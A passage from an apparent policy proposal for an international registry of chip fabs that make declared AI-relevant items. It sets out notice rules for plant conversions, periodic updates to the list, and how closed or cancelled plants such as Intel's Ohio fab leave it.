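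Conversions need a separate rule because they leave less time. A company that wants to make declared items in an unlisted building should give at least 90 days' notice before moving in the tools. The same notice should apply before it buys a working fab for this purpose, as Micron did at Tongluo. A listed fab that only changes from one advanced process to another could report the change within 30 days. TSMC continually converts tools from 5 to 3 nanometres, and waiting for approval each time would slow production without giving inspectors much more information.

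The parties should update the list every six months and review its definitions every year. The annual review would cover the process threshold, new packaging methods, chips without HBM and any change in the limit on training runs. A plant that meets an existing definition should join the list automatically, even if the parties disagree about other changes, so that no government can veto its entry.

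A closed plant should stay on the list until inspectors have counted its remaining wafers, dies, HBM stacks and masks and traced its main tools to a buyer or a scrapyard. If another chipmaker buys the tools, it should report where it will install them, and do so before they leave the old site. A cancelled project should keep its provisional entry until inspectors have confirmed what happened to any tools already delivered and who will use the building. This could apply to Intel's Ohio fab. Intel said in July 2025 that it might abandon the fab if it could not find more customers, although it was still building in June 2026.
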